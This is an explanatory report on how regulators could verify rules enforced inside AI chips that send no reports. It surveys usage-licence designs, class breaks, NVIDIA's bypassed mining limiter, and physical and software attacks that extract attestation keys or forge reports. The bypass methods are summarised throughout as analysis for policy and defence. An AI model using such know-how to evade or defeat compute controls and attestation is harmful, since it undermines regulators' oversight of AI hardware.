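# How regulators could check rules enforced inside AI chips that send no reports

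## What is silent enforcement on a chip, and what can a regulator see of it?

Silent local enforcement means that an AI chip applies a rule by itself and sends nothing about it to the regulator or the maker. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The rule might limit how much work the chip can do without fresh permission, or which other chips it can exchange data with. As long as the rule works, it prevents the forbidden computation, and nobody has to collect information about what the operator (whoever holds and runs the chip) is doing. But the chip also sends nothing if the rule fails, so the regulator can't tell from the lack of reports whether the rule is still working.

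Silent enforcement is still mostly a proposal for AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and placed on-chip metering of computation among those that still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. NVIDIA, the market leader, says its chips contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware.

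### Firmware, keys and the root of trust

Firmware is the software closest to the hardware. It starts the chip and controls its basic functions. The chip's maker writes it, and *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that on today's AI chips it is closed-source and carries the maker's digital signature. The signature matters because anyone who could load their own firmware could remove any rule the maker had put there.

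A digital signature depends on a pair of large, mathematically linked numbers called keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message hasn't been altered since, but can't use the public key to make new signatures. In secure boot, the chip uses the maker's public key to check the firmware at every start, and runs it only if the signature is valid. An outdated version that the maker signed would still pass this check, despite its old flaws, so many chips also contain a counter that can only go up, and reject any firmware version below it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, concluded from NVIDIA's public documentation that its H100 chip has both protections.

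Something has to check the first piece of firmware, and nothing earlier can check that component. It is called the root of trust, the small part of a chip, with its secret key, on which every other security check depends. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." The chip can also use the secret key to sign statements about itself, which a distant party can check against a public key on file. Anyone who extracts the secret key can sign the same statements on another machine, and the signatures will pass the same check.

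### The usage allowance, step by step

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data packets. Every block also stores a number, the usage allowance, and the rule consists of what happens to that number:

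1. At power-on the allowance is zero, so the operation that the block controls is off.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for use only once. Other circuitry collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them, probably by way of the chip's owner, to an authoriser, which could be a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that particular nonce with its private key and returns it.
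4. The block checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the allowance rises by a specified amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one.
6. At zero the block halts the logic it controls until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce is there to stop an operator from reusing a licence, because the block generates a new number each round. Petrie puts the chance of an accidental match at about one in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after 36 trillion earlier licences. The wired-in key is public, so the block contains no secret worth stealing. Because there are so many blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the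 H100.

A chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a regulator's order to stop, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They consider a licence that expires the only reliable form of remote off-switch. The chip needs a new licence to keep running, so the regulator can stop it by withholding the next one, even if the chip is in a shielded room with no internet connection.

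This mechanism is not perfectly silent. About 10 kB of nonces has to leave the chip when it asks for licences, and the authoriser learns that somebody wants one. It learns little more than that. A random number contains no record of what the chip computed or where it stood, and in the main version of the design it does not even identify the chip. (Petrie also sketches a variant that builds the nonce from a block's serial number and a counter.)

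The earlier firmware version, which Petrie designed in 2024 for chips already on the market, comes closer to silent enforcement. Each licence is a small file that contains one chip's ID, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. The chip records the licence number so that it cannot accept the same file twice. An operator can email the regulator a list of chip IDs and load the licences that come back, so the chips need no connection to anyone. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days. This arrangement also lets an operator stockpile licences and keep computing for a while after the regulator stops issuing them.

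Commercial licences for chip functions already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock certain functions of a chip they already own.

### A limit on connections

Another kind of rule needs no licences. Training a frontier AI system takes many chips joined by very fast links, so a rule can restrict those links. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", in which chips come assembled in a pod, with fast links to each other and only slow links to anything outside. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if a test fails. A looser version, the "adjustable cap", gives each chip a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partner chips, which only an authorised party can raise.

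A fixed set has no renewals, so the regulator receives nothing from a pod after it leaves the factory and cannot tell remotely whether the pod is working as intended or someone has managed to extend it. The usage allowance does produce licence requests, but they are weak evidence. If a chip's requests stop, the chip may be broken, retired or switched off, or someone may have defeated the rule and no longer need licences. If the requests continue, the rule may still have been defeated, since an operator who had got round the blocks could keep asking for licences to appear compliant.

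### Why anyone would want this

AI developers worry that data leaving their chips could reveal trade secrets, and governments have the same worry about military systems, where more is at stake. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that enforcing rules on the chip would reduce the need to share data and would prevent violations instead of leaving the authorities to punish them afterwards. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a 2024 memo, proposes a second processor that checks the work of each AI chip from inside the same sealed case. It argues that these local checks would remove the need for central chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections.

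That promise depends on a requirement in the same memo that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. Inspections are unnecessary if the requirement holds, but a regulator who has given up registries and inspections has also given up the usual ways of finding out if it doesn't.

### Three questions about one fleet

Suppose a fleet of 100,000 AI chips, all with the usage allowance built in, is spread across 100 sites with 1,000 chips at each. That size is realistic for a single large developer; O'Gara and colleagues note that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s. If each chip requests new licences twice a day, a rate Petrie uses in one of the calculations for the 2025 design, the regulator's servers would receive roughly 2 GB of nonces daily. The regulator would still not know three things.

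**Does the rule work as designed?** The answer is the same for every chip that shares the design, so nobody has to visit the 100 sites to find out. Petrie recommends auditing the physical layout, to confirm that every path through the chip passes several security blocks, and taking apart a statistical sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorised changes. Examining a few chips in a good laboratory could settle the question for all 100,000, within the limits of the laboratory's skill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of chips.

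**Has this chip been tampered with?** This question is about one chip at one moment, so a fleet of 100,000 chips needs 100,000 separate answers, and any of them can change the day after an inspector leaves. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between tamper-proof measures, which put tampering beyond the ability and budget of every relevant attacker, and tamper-evident ones, which do not prevent tampering but let an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply. Ansari argues, by analogy with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the tamper-evident standard is the right one for governing AI chips because absolute tamper-proofing is too much to ask. This seems sensible, but it suits chips that send no reports poorly, because somebody has to go into the locked data centre to find a broken seal.

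**The evasion rate** is the share of all chips covered by the rule that are escaping it. It is probably the hardest of the three to learn, because the people who could supply the number are hiding it. Export controls illustrate the difficulty. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and press investigations have exposed just over ten smuggling schemes, which is only a minimum. Feldgoise said that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. Suppose the regulator has caught 500 chips escaping the rule in the fleet of 100,000. That count fits two very different evasion rates. If half of all evasion stays hidden, 1,000 chips are escaping and the rate is 1%, but if nine tenths stays hidden, 5,000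 are escaping and the rate is 5%.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, Petrie observed in 2024 that smugglers would need to file false licence applications to keep their chips running. If they succeeded, the chips would evade the rule even though the design worked as intended and nobody had tampered with the hardware, so an inspector who opened one would find nothing wrong with it.

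The harm from a given evasion rate depends on the rule. Under the usage allowance, an operator who unlocks one chip gains the computing power of one chip. The connection limit is more fragile. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could pass training updates between pods that otherwise comply. An evasion rate well under 1% might then be enough to join many small clusters into a large one.

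### From silence to continuous reporting

Proposals differ in how much they let the regulator find out. The table lists them in order, from those that give the regulator the least information to those that provide it most regularly.

| Design | What reaches the regulator | When |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, or at most requests for new licences | Never, or at each renewal |
| Log on the device | A record of the chip's past activity | When someone collects it |
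| Attestation on demand | A statement, signed with the chip's own key, about what firmware or software it is running | When an authorised party asks |
| Inspection | Whatever inspectors find: which chips are present, and whether they show signs of interference | At each visit |
| Continuous reporting | Telemetry, meaning data about the chip's use or state that it sends out routinely | All the time |

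A hybrid design combines local enforcement with one or more of the three methods in the middle rows. Petrie's proposals lean that way. The 2025 paper suggests that the security blocks could one day keep a shared log of the computations they have allowed. The 2024 paper recommends unannounced inspections where possible, as well as attestation, so that a regulator can confirm that an operator has used up its old licences before issuing more. People who favour enforcement on the chip therefore do not always want it to be completely silent.

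NVIDIA already offers data-centre operators a free service that is in effect the reverse of silent enforcement, since it sends plenty of reports but enforces no rule. According to NVIDIA's post introducing the service, called Fleet Intelligence, a small program on each machine streams data on power, temperature, errors and utilisation to NVIDIA's cloud. The service also runs integrity checks, daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its own state, a remote server compares them with the expected values, and the operator sees a pass or a fail. These checks work on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The service is optional and cannot change how a chip is configured, and its customers are the operators, not a regulator.

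According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters that record what a current chip has done. If the 100 sites sent the regulator live figures from such counters, the extra data would not necessarily be better evidence, because the regulator would have to trust the operator for every figure.

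## Why can a chip rule fail everywhere without the regulator noticing?

Chips of the same model share a design, so a design flaw is in all of them from the day they ship. A class break is one flaw or leaked secret that defeats every device of the same design. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar who has opened one still has to pick the next. The electronic locks in a hotel may share a flaw that lets an attacker make a key card for every door. If the attacker publishes the software that makes the cards, people with no skill can open the doors too.

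Other attacks work on only one device at a time. According to Petrie, an attacker would need to make thousands of high-precision edits to the circuits of every chip to defeat the usage allowance. The design is meant to resist a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If the project spent all of that money on physical work, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip. If it spent the same amount on a class break, such as a way to forge licences, the cost per chip would be $10,000 for 100,000 chips and $1,000 for a million.

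Repeated physical work is also harder to hide. Suppose altering each chip carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project, perhaps because an employee talks. The chance of altering 10,000 chips without exposure is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. With a class break, only a few people may need to know the secret.

Schneier compares isolated failures to house fires, which strike a few homes each year, and class breaks to floods, which strike the whole neighbourhood or nobody. If chip rules failed one at a time, a regulator would see a few cases at first and could watch the number grow. A class break may give no such warning, and unlike a flood, people cause it by looking for the weakest point.

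### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried a locally enforced rule on millions of graphics cards. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant guessing answers to a mathematical puzzle, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that the new RTX 3060's driver, the software that runs the card, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%.

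The first news reports that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter were false. They were based on a screenshot, posted by an anonymous Twitter account on 10 March, that seemed to show an RTX 3060 mining at full speed. Two days later, The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) established that the card was mining a different currency, which the limiter did not cover. The article cited an NVIDIA spokesman, who had said that a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. A mining expert told The Block that only an NVIDIA employee could get round it.

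Within days, NVIDIA accidentally bypassed its own mining limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported on 16 March that the company had sent developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked the complete limiting code. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, tested it and found that their cards mined at full speed. The cards accepted the driver because it carried NVIDIA's genuine signature. NVIDIA withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. Some other checks remained, and the driver did not run on Linux, which large mining operations preferred.

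In May 2021, NVIDIA extended the limit to three more models under the name Lite Hash Rate. Wuebbling told customers in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it applied only to newly made cards. The limit held for about three months, until a mining program called NBMiner raised the hash rate from 50% to about 70% of normal in mid-August, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*, put the new rate for one model, the RTX 3060 Ti, at up to 41 million guesses per second, compared with about 60 million without a limit.

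On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced in a tweet that it had completely defeated the limiter, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). In a test described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the software raised an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 77 million to about 109 million hashes per second. The software did not at first defeat a newer version of the limiter on two models. Twelve days after the first announcement, NiceHash offered 90% of full performance on those as well, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

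In October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, NVIDIA itself reportedly removed the mining limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) credits the discovery to a Reddit user who measured a card running at twice the usual rate.

### Would anyone have known if the evaders had kept quiet?

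NVIDIA probably would not have learned from the cards themselves that its mining limiter had failed. People learned of the failures because somebody advertised them or measured a card, and none of the reports mentions a signal from the cards that would have alerted NVIDIA. NiceHash's business depends on people using its mining software, so it had a reason to announce its unlock, but it kept the method secret, presumably to hinder a fix, according to Mann in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. A hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless NVIDIA met its terms, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* recalls. The makers of custom RTX 3060 cards without the limit needed customers, and those cards came to light on a Chinese second-hand site, according to Digital Trends' *This crafty crypto mining hack bypasses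 Nvidia’s LHR limiter*.

A mining company that wrote its own unlock and used it only in its own warehouse would have had no reason to tell anyone, and this may have happened. The public dates show only that someone had beaten the limiter by then. Others could have done so privately months earlier.

A break is more likely to go unnoticed with AI chips than with mining cards, for two reasons. First, mining cards belonged to a great many owners, so anyone who wanted to free most of them had to publish a tool, which was hard to miss. A single AI developer may run 100,000 chips, so it could keep a class break secret and still escape the rule on a scale that matters. Second, outsiders can't check AI chips as easily. Anyone with a gaming card could run a mining program and read the hash rate, but few hobbyists own a frontier AI chip, and a data centre's neighbours can't tell what its chips are computing.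 Academic researchers reduce the risk somewhat, because they usually publish their attacks on secure hardware.

Film companies have had similar trouble with copy protection. In 1999 programmers extracted a poorly protected key from a software DVD player, and weaknesses in the encryption then let others work out many more keys. HDCP, which encrypts video sent from a player to a screen, gave every device its own keys but derived them all from one master key. Cryptographers warned in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to reconstruct the master key. It appeared on the internet in 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone who had it could make unlimited new device keys. In both cases the public found out because someone chose to publish, so these cases don't show how many other keys leaked to people who kept them secret.

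### What a year without news is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when evidence comes in, and here the evidence is that nothing has come in. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% estimate that someone has broken the rule, and that if it is broken, there is a 20% chance of hearing about it within a year. Ignore false reports for now. A quiet year can then happen in two ways:

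- The rule is broken and no news gets out: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.
- The rule is intact, so there is no news to hear: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90.

The revised estimate is the share of quiet years in which the rule is broken:

P(broken | no news) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

After a year of silence, the regulator's estimate of the chance that the rule has failed has dropped only from 10% to about 8%, so the silence is very weak evidence that the rule works. If the regulator had a 95% chance of hearing about a failure, the same silence would be strong evidence, because the estimate would fall to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.90), or about 0.6%.

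| Chance of hearing of a break within a year | Estimate after a quiet year, starting from 10% | Estimate after a quiet year, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 44% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% |

Waiting longer may not reassure the regulator either, because attackers keep trying to break the rule. If they have a 5% chance each year of breaking a rule that is still intact, and the regulator still has a 20% chance each year of hearing about a break, the estimated chance that the rule is broken rises from 8% after the first quiet year to about 10% after the second and 12% after the third, and levels off at about 21%. With a 95% chance of hearing, the estimate would level off at about 0.3%.

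False reports also make a report weaker evidence that a rule has failed. In the first-year example, if an intact rule had a 5% chance of attracting a false report like the one of March 2021, a report would raise the estimated chance that the rule has failed from 10% to only about 31% until someone checked it.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance of hearing about a broken rule on AI chips. The mining limiter was probably close to the 95% row, since it had thousands of testers and attackers who wanted publicity. A rule on AI chips with neither seems closer to the 20% row. A regulator could raise the chance by paying outsiders to attack sample chips and report what they find, though this would reveal design flaws but not thefts of the regulator's keys.

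### Which defences need contact with the chip?

Chip makers can limit a class break by giving chips different keys, which requires no contact with the chips after they leave the factory. Petrie recommends that any secrets stored on a chip be unique, so that reading one does not unlock many, and that the authoriser use different signing keys for different batches. If the fleet of 100,000 chips came in ten equal batches, a thief who stole one signing key could license only 10,000 of them. HDCP shows that the keys also have to be independent of each other. Separate keys don't help if the flaw is in the circuit that checks them, because every chip has that circuit.

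Varied designs deal with that problem, and they too are fixed at the factory. Petrie suggests putting several kinds of security block on each chip, with different layouts and signature algorithms, so that anyone who could fool one kind would still face the others. Some blocks could use no cryptography. Such a block would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser and request a random selection of them each time, and a valid licence would contain the right bits. An attacker who had seen five years of these licences would still need roughly a year of guessing to forge one. The drawback is that engineers have to design and test several circuits instead of one.

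Revoking a key means telling devices to stop accepting it. Someone must first discover that the key has leaked, and the message must then reach every device that still accepts it. Copy-protection schemes deliver revocation lists on new discs, so a player that never goes online still receives the list when its owner plays a new film. A regulator could put a similar list inside each new usage licence, but an operator who can forge licences no longer needs the regulator's and so would never load the list. The problem is worse in Petrie's main design, because the public key is part of the circuit and no message can replace it. Petrie therefore concentrates on preventing key theft, for example by requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

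Firmware and driver updates can repair a flaw after sale, but they too need a way to reach the chip and an owner who installs them. Tom's Hardware pointed out that miners could stay on their current drivers and keep the full hash rate. The counter that rejects old firmware doesn't prevent this, since it moves forward only after the chip has accepted a newer version. A regulator that issues licences has more power than NVIDIA had, because it can refuse to renew until the operator updates. But it would need evidence that the operator had installed the update, and it would have no power over an operator who no longer needed licences. An update can also switch off the rule by mistake on every chip that accepts its valid signature, as happened with NVIDIA's faulty driver.

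Revocation and updates begin only when someone knows about the break. If the break stays secret, the regulator's only protections are the separate keys and varied designs it asked for before the chips were made.

### Signature algorithms that nobody can replace

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The code that checks the first signature when the chip starts up is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. A chip designed today might be in use for 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, an article about an open-source design for a root of trust. If the fixed code can check only ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, anyone who learned to forge ECDSA signatures could run their own code from start-up. Petrie's main security block also uses ECDSA. A forger could license every chip with such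 blocks, without opening one or stealing a key, unless other kinds of block prevented it.

The usual worry is that a large quantum computer could break ECDSA and similar algorithms. The OpenTitan article cites expert estimates that put the chance of this at 17–31% by 2033. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist such a machine. In an online discussion, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, one participant proposed the phrase "Trust-Now-Forge-Later" for the risk that devices whose trusted keys are fixed at manufacture will keep accepting an old key's signatures after attackers have learned to forge them.

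The danger no longer depends only on quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government, and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so a regulator whose chips rely on ECDSA can't tell from the statement whether its rule is affected.

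These weaknesses went unreported for years, and then Anthropic and OpenAI found them independently within months of each other. That makes it more plausible that somebody else could find them, or already has. Both companies reported what they found, but an operator who wanted to forge licences would keep it secret.

The US National Security Agency had already urged a faster move to post-quantum algorithms for the most sensitive government systems. In its 2 December release, reproduced in full in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the agency warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition." Buyers who leave out quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware.

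A newer algorithm can still be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production systems, but a chip maker who had wired HAWK into a circuit could not have removed it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness depends on being able to change algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them.

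That ability is a risk when a rule has to hold against the chip's own operator. If the maker can replace the code that checks signatures, an attacker may find a way to replace it too, and Petrie chose a hardwired key partly to rule out such changes. A safer compromise is to build in two algorithms based on different mathematics and require a valid signature under both. An attacker would then have to break both, and the chip would need no contact with anyone. If both failed, the regulator would have to wait years for new chips to replace the old ones.

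## How well has secure hardware withstood attackers who hold the device?

An operator who can't forge signatures or steal the regulator's keys can still attack the chip itself. Nobody has yet built an AI chip with the usage allowance, so it has no track record. The closest technology with one is the secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide this protection on a server's main processor. NVIDIA offers similar protection on its AI chips under the name confidential computing.

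Enclaves also produce attestations, which let a remote party check what software is running. Each attestation contains a measurement, a short number that the processor computes from the software it has loaded.

### Whom enclaves are meant to keep out

A typical enclave customer rents a server from a cloud company and doesn't want that company to read the customer's data. The enclave protects the data from the company's software and from administrators who control that software. It isn't guaranteed to withstand someone who opens the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains that the design assumes that whoever physically hosts the hardware won't attack it. The host is usually the same company that employs the administrators, so the customer still has to trust that company not to tamper with the hardware.

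A regulator can't divide the operator in this way. The operator of an AI chip hosts the hardware, runs the software and may profit from breaking the rule. Unlike a remote attacker, it can practise on spare chips and ruin some of them, put old firmware back, and take months over the work. The data centre's guards won't stop it, because they work for the operator. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes using enclaves to check proprietary software, concludes that a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to the machine, even though the formal guarantees are supposed to cover that case.

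### From software flaws to voltage faults

The early attacks on SGX needed no physical access. In 2018, Foreshadow used software alone to read data from enclaves and obtain attestation keys. Plundervolt, disclosed in December 2019, required full control of the machine's software but no equipment. Disturbing the processor's voltage caused errors in an enclave's calculations, and the wrong results revealed secret keys. Intel released updates against both attacks.

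In 2021, a team led by Robert Buhren used voltage faults to attack AMD's security processor, the small separate processor that serves as the root of trust. According to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the team ran its own firmware on the processor and could extract the secrets behind its attestation keys on three generations of AMD chips. The attack typically required opening the server's case. AMD had previously been able to say that the two newer generations had no such vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers*.

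Software flaws kept appearing too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists the Downfall attack on SGX and the CacheWarp attack on SEV-SNP in 2023, then two attacks on TDX in 2024. Software updates can usually fix such flaws, and AMD responded to CacheWarp with one.

### Three cheap attacks in 2025

On 30 September 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that extracted protected data from both Intel and AMD servers using a home-made circuit board that cost less than €50. The attacker needed only limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker might have, and the researchers say the attack leaves no trace. In 2024, the same group had published a related attack, BadRAM, which Intel and AMD fixed with updates. Battering RAM got past those fixes, according to the announcement of a talk at TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter*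 (2026).

The WireTap attack, which a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the same day, extracted an attestation key from an SGX server. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and can all be bought second-hand. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that uses enclaves, says the attack took under 45 minutes. The researchers used the key to forge an attestation and join the test version of a cryptocurrency network, which then sent them one of its central secrets.

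Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. Four weeks later, much of the WireTap team extended its work to current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the highest trust rating, again for less than $1,000. On AMD's newest servers, the team took signing keys from software running inside an enclave, but not AMD's own attestation key. The attacker also had to control the operating system, which a server's operator already does. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while the engineer's essay puts it at about 15.

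Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so the new price was at least 170 times lower. This drop is a reason for caution about any chip rule whose security depends on physical attacks being expensive, including the usage allowance, which Petrie says would cost $100,000 per chip to defeat. That figure is for different and much harder work, on the circuits inside the chip, but nobody has tried to do that work cheaply.

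Neither company plans to repair the hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its replies to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). An update couldn't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel used weaker encryption on servers to protect up to 1 TB, according to Chuang and colleagues.

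### What 2026 added

Two of the attacks of 2026 target AMD enclaves and need no physical access. The first, Fabricked, lets a malicious operator read protected memory and forge attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. AMD had fixes ready by the end of 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version numbers that customers should look for in an attestation to confirm that a server has the fix.

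That check works only if an operator can't lie about the version, and the second attack undermined it on one generation of chips. AMD's design gives each firmware version its own signing key. The security processor starts from a root secret and puts it through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. For version *v* it does this 255 − *v* times:

key material for version *v* = H<sup>255−v</sup>(root secret)

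Version 10 therefore receives the result of 245 rounds and version 11 the result of 244. Someone who breaks version 11 can run one more round to get version 10's key, but someone who breaks version 10 can't reverse a round to get version 11's, so a flaw in old firmware shouldn't let anyone impersonate new firmware. But anyone who learns the root secret can calculate the key for every version.

Shen and Qin obtained that root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP, using only software. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw they had used. One form of their attack leaves a permanent change in the processor, which an inspector might find, but the forged report would not reveal it. AMD replied that one of its specialists saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a flaw the company had already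 disclosed. This reply isn't very convincing, because the separate keys were supposed to make old flaws harmless. The first flaw is in start-up code that nobody can change, and an operator can reinstall the old firmware that exposes it.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that its stated guarantees don't cover. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes one that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. AMD called the flaw out of scope but released fixes for several generations of server chips.

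In November, *Hello Again* (2026) reported a physical attack on the counters that stop an Intel or AMD computer from accepting an outdated copy of its stored data. These counters are in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. The researchers built a custom circuit board for the attack and tried it on a laptop. They found a weakness in AMD machines that doesn't depend on any flaw in the memory chip. An operator who could restore old data might be able to use the same licence twice, so a chip rule is safer if its counters are inside the AI chip itself, as in Petrie's main design.

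| Attack | Product | Access and equipment | What the attacker obtained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Intel SGX | Software only | Enclave data, attestation keys | Updates |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Intel SGX | Software only | Secret keys used in an enclave | Updates |
| Voltage faults (2021) | AMD security processor | Opened server | Control of firmware, secrets behind attestation keys | Physical attacks out of scope |
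| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to motherboard, under €50 | Protected data | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Physical access, under $1,000 | Attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system, under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, other secrets on AMD | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Software only | Protected data, forged reports | Updates |
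| Root secret extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software only | Keys for every firmware version | No action considered necessary |

### What each kind of attack would do to a chip rule

An attacker reading a chip's secrets is the worst outcome for a cloud customer but may not matter much to a regulator, because the security blocks in the main version of the usage allowance hold no secrets. Petrie's blocks without cryptography are more vulnerable, because an operator who read their secret bits could write its own licences for them.

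**Changing a chip's behaviour** defeats the rule directly. The closest precedent is the 2021 attack on AMD, which replaced the firmware on the component that was supposed to reject unauthorised firmware. Petrie's 2024 design enforces licences in firmware, so it would be vulnerable to a similar attack. The 2025 design builds the rule into the circuits, so replacing the firmware would not remove it. A voltage fault might still cause a block to accept an invalid licence, but this is untested because nobody has built the blocks.

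**Stealing an attestation key** doesn't change the rule itself, but it lets an attacker make a false report look genuine, because the regulator's software can check only that the right key signed the report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team signed a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest rating. A forged report can be worse for a regulator than no report, because it may lead the regulator to cancel an inspection, while a regulator that receives nothing at least knows it has no evidence.

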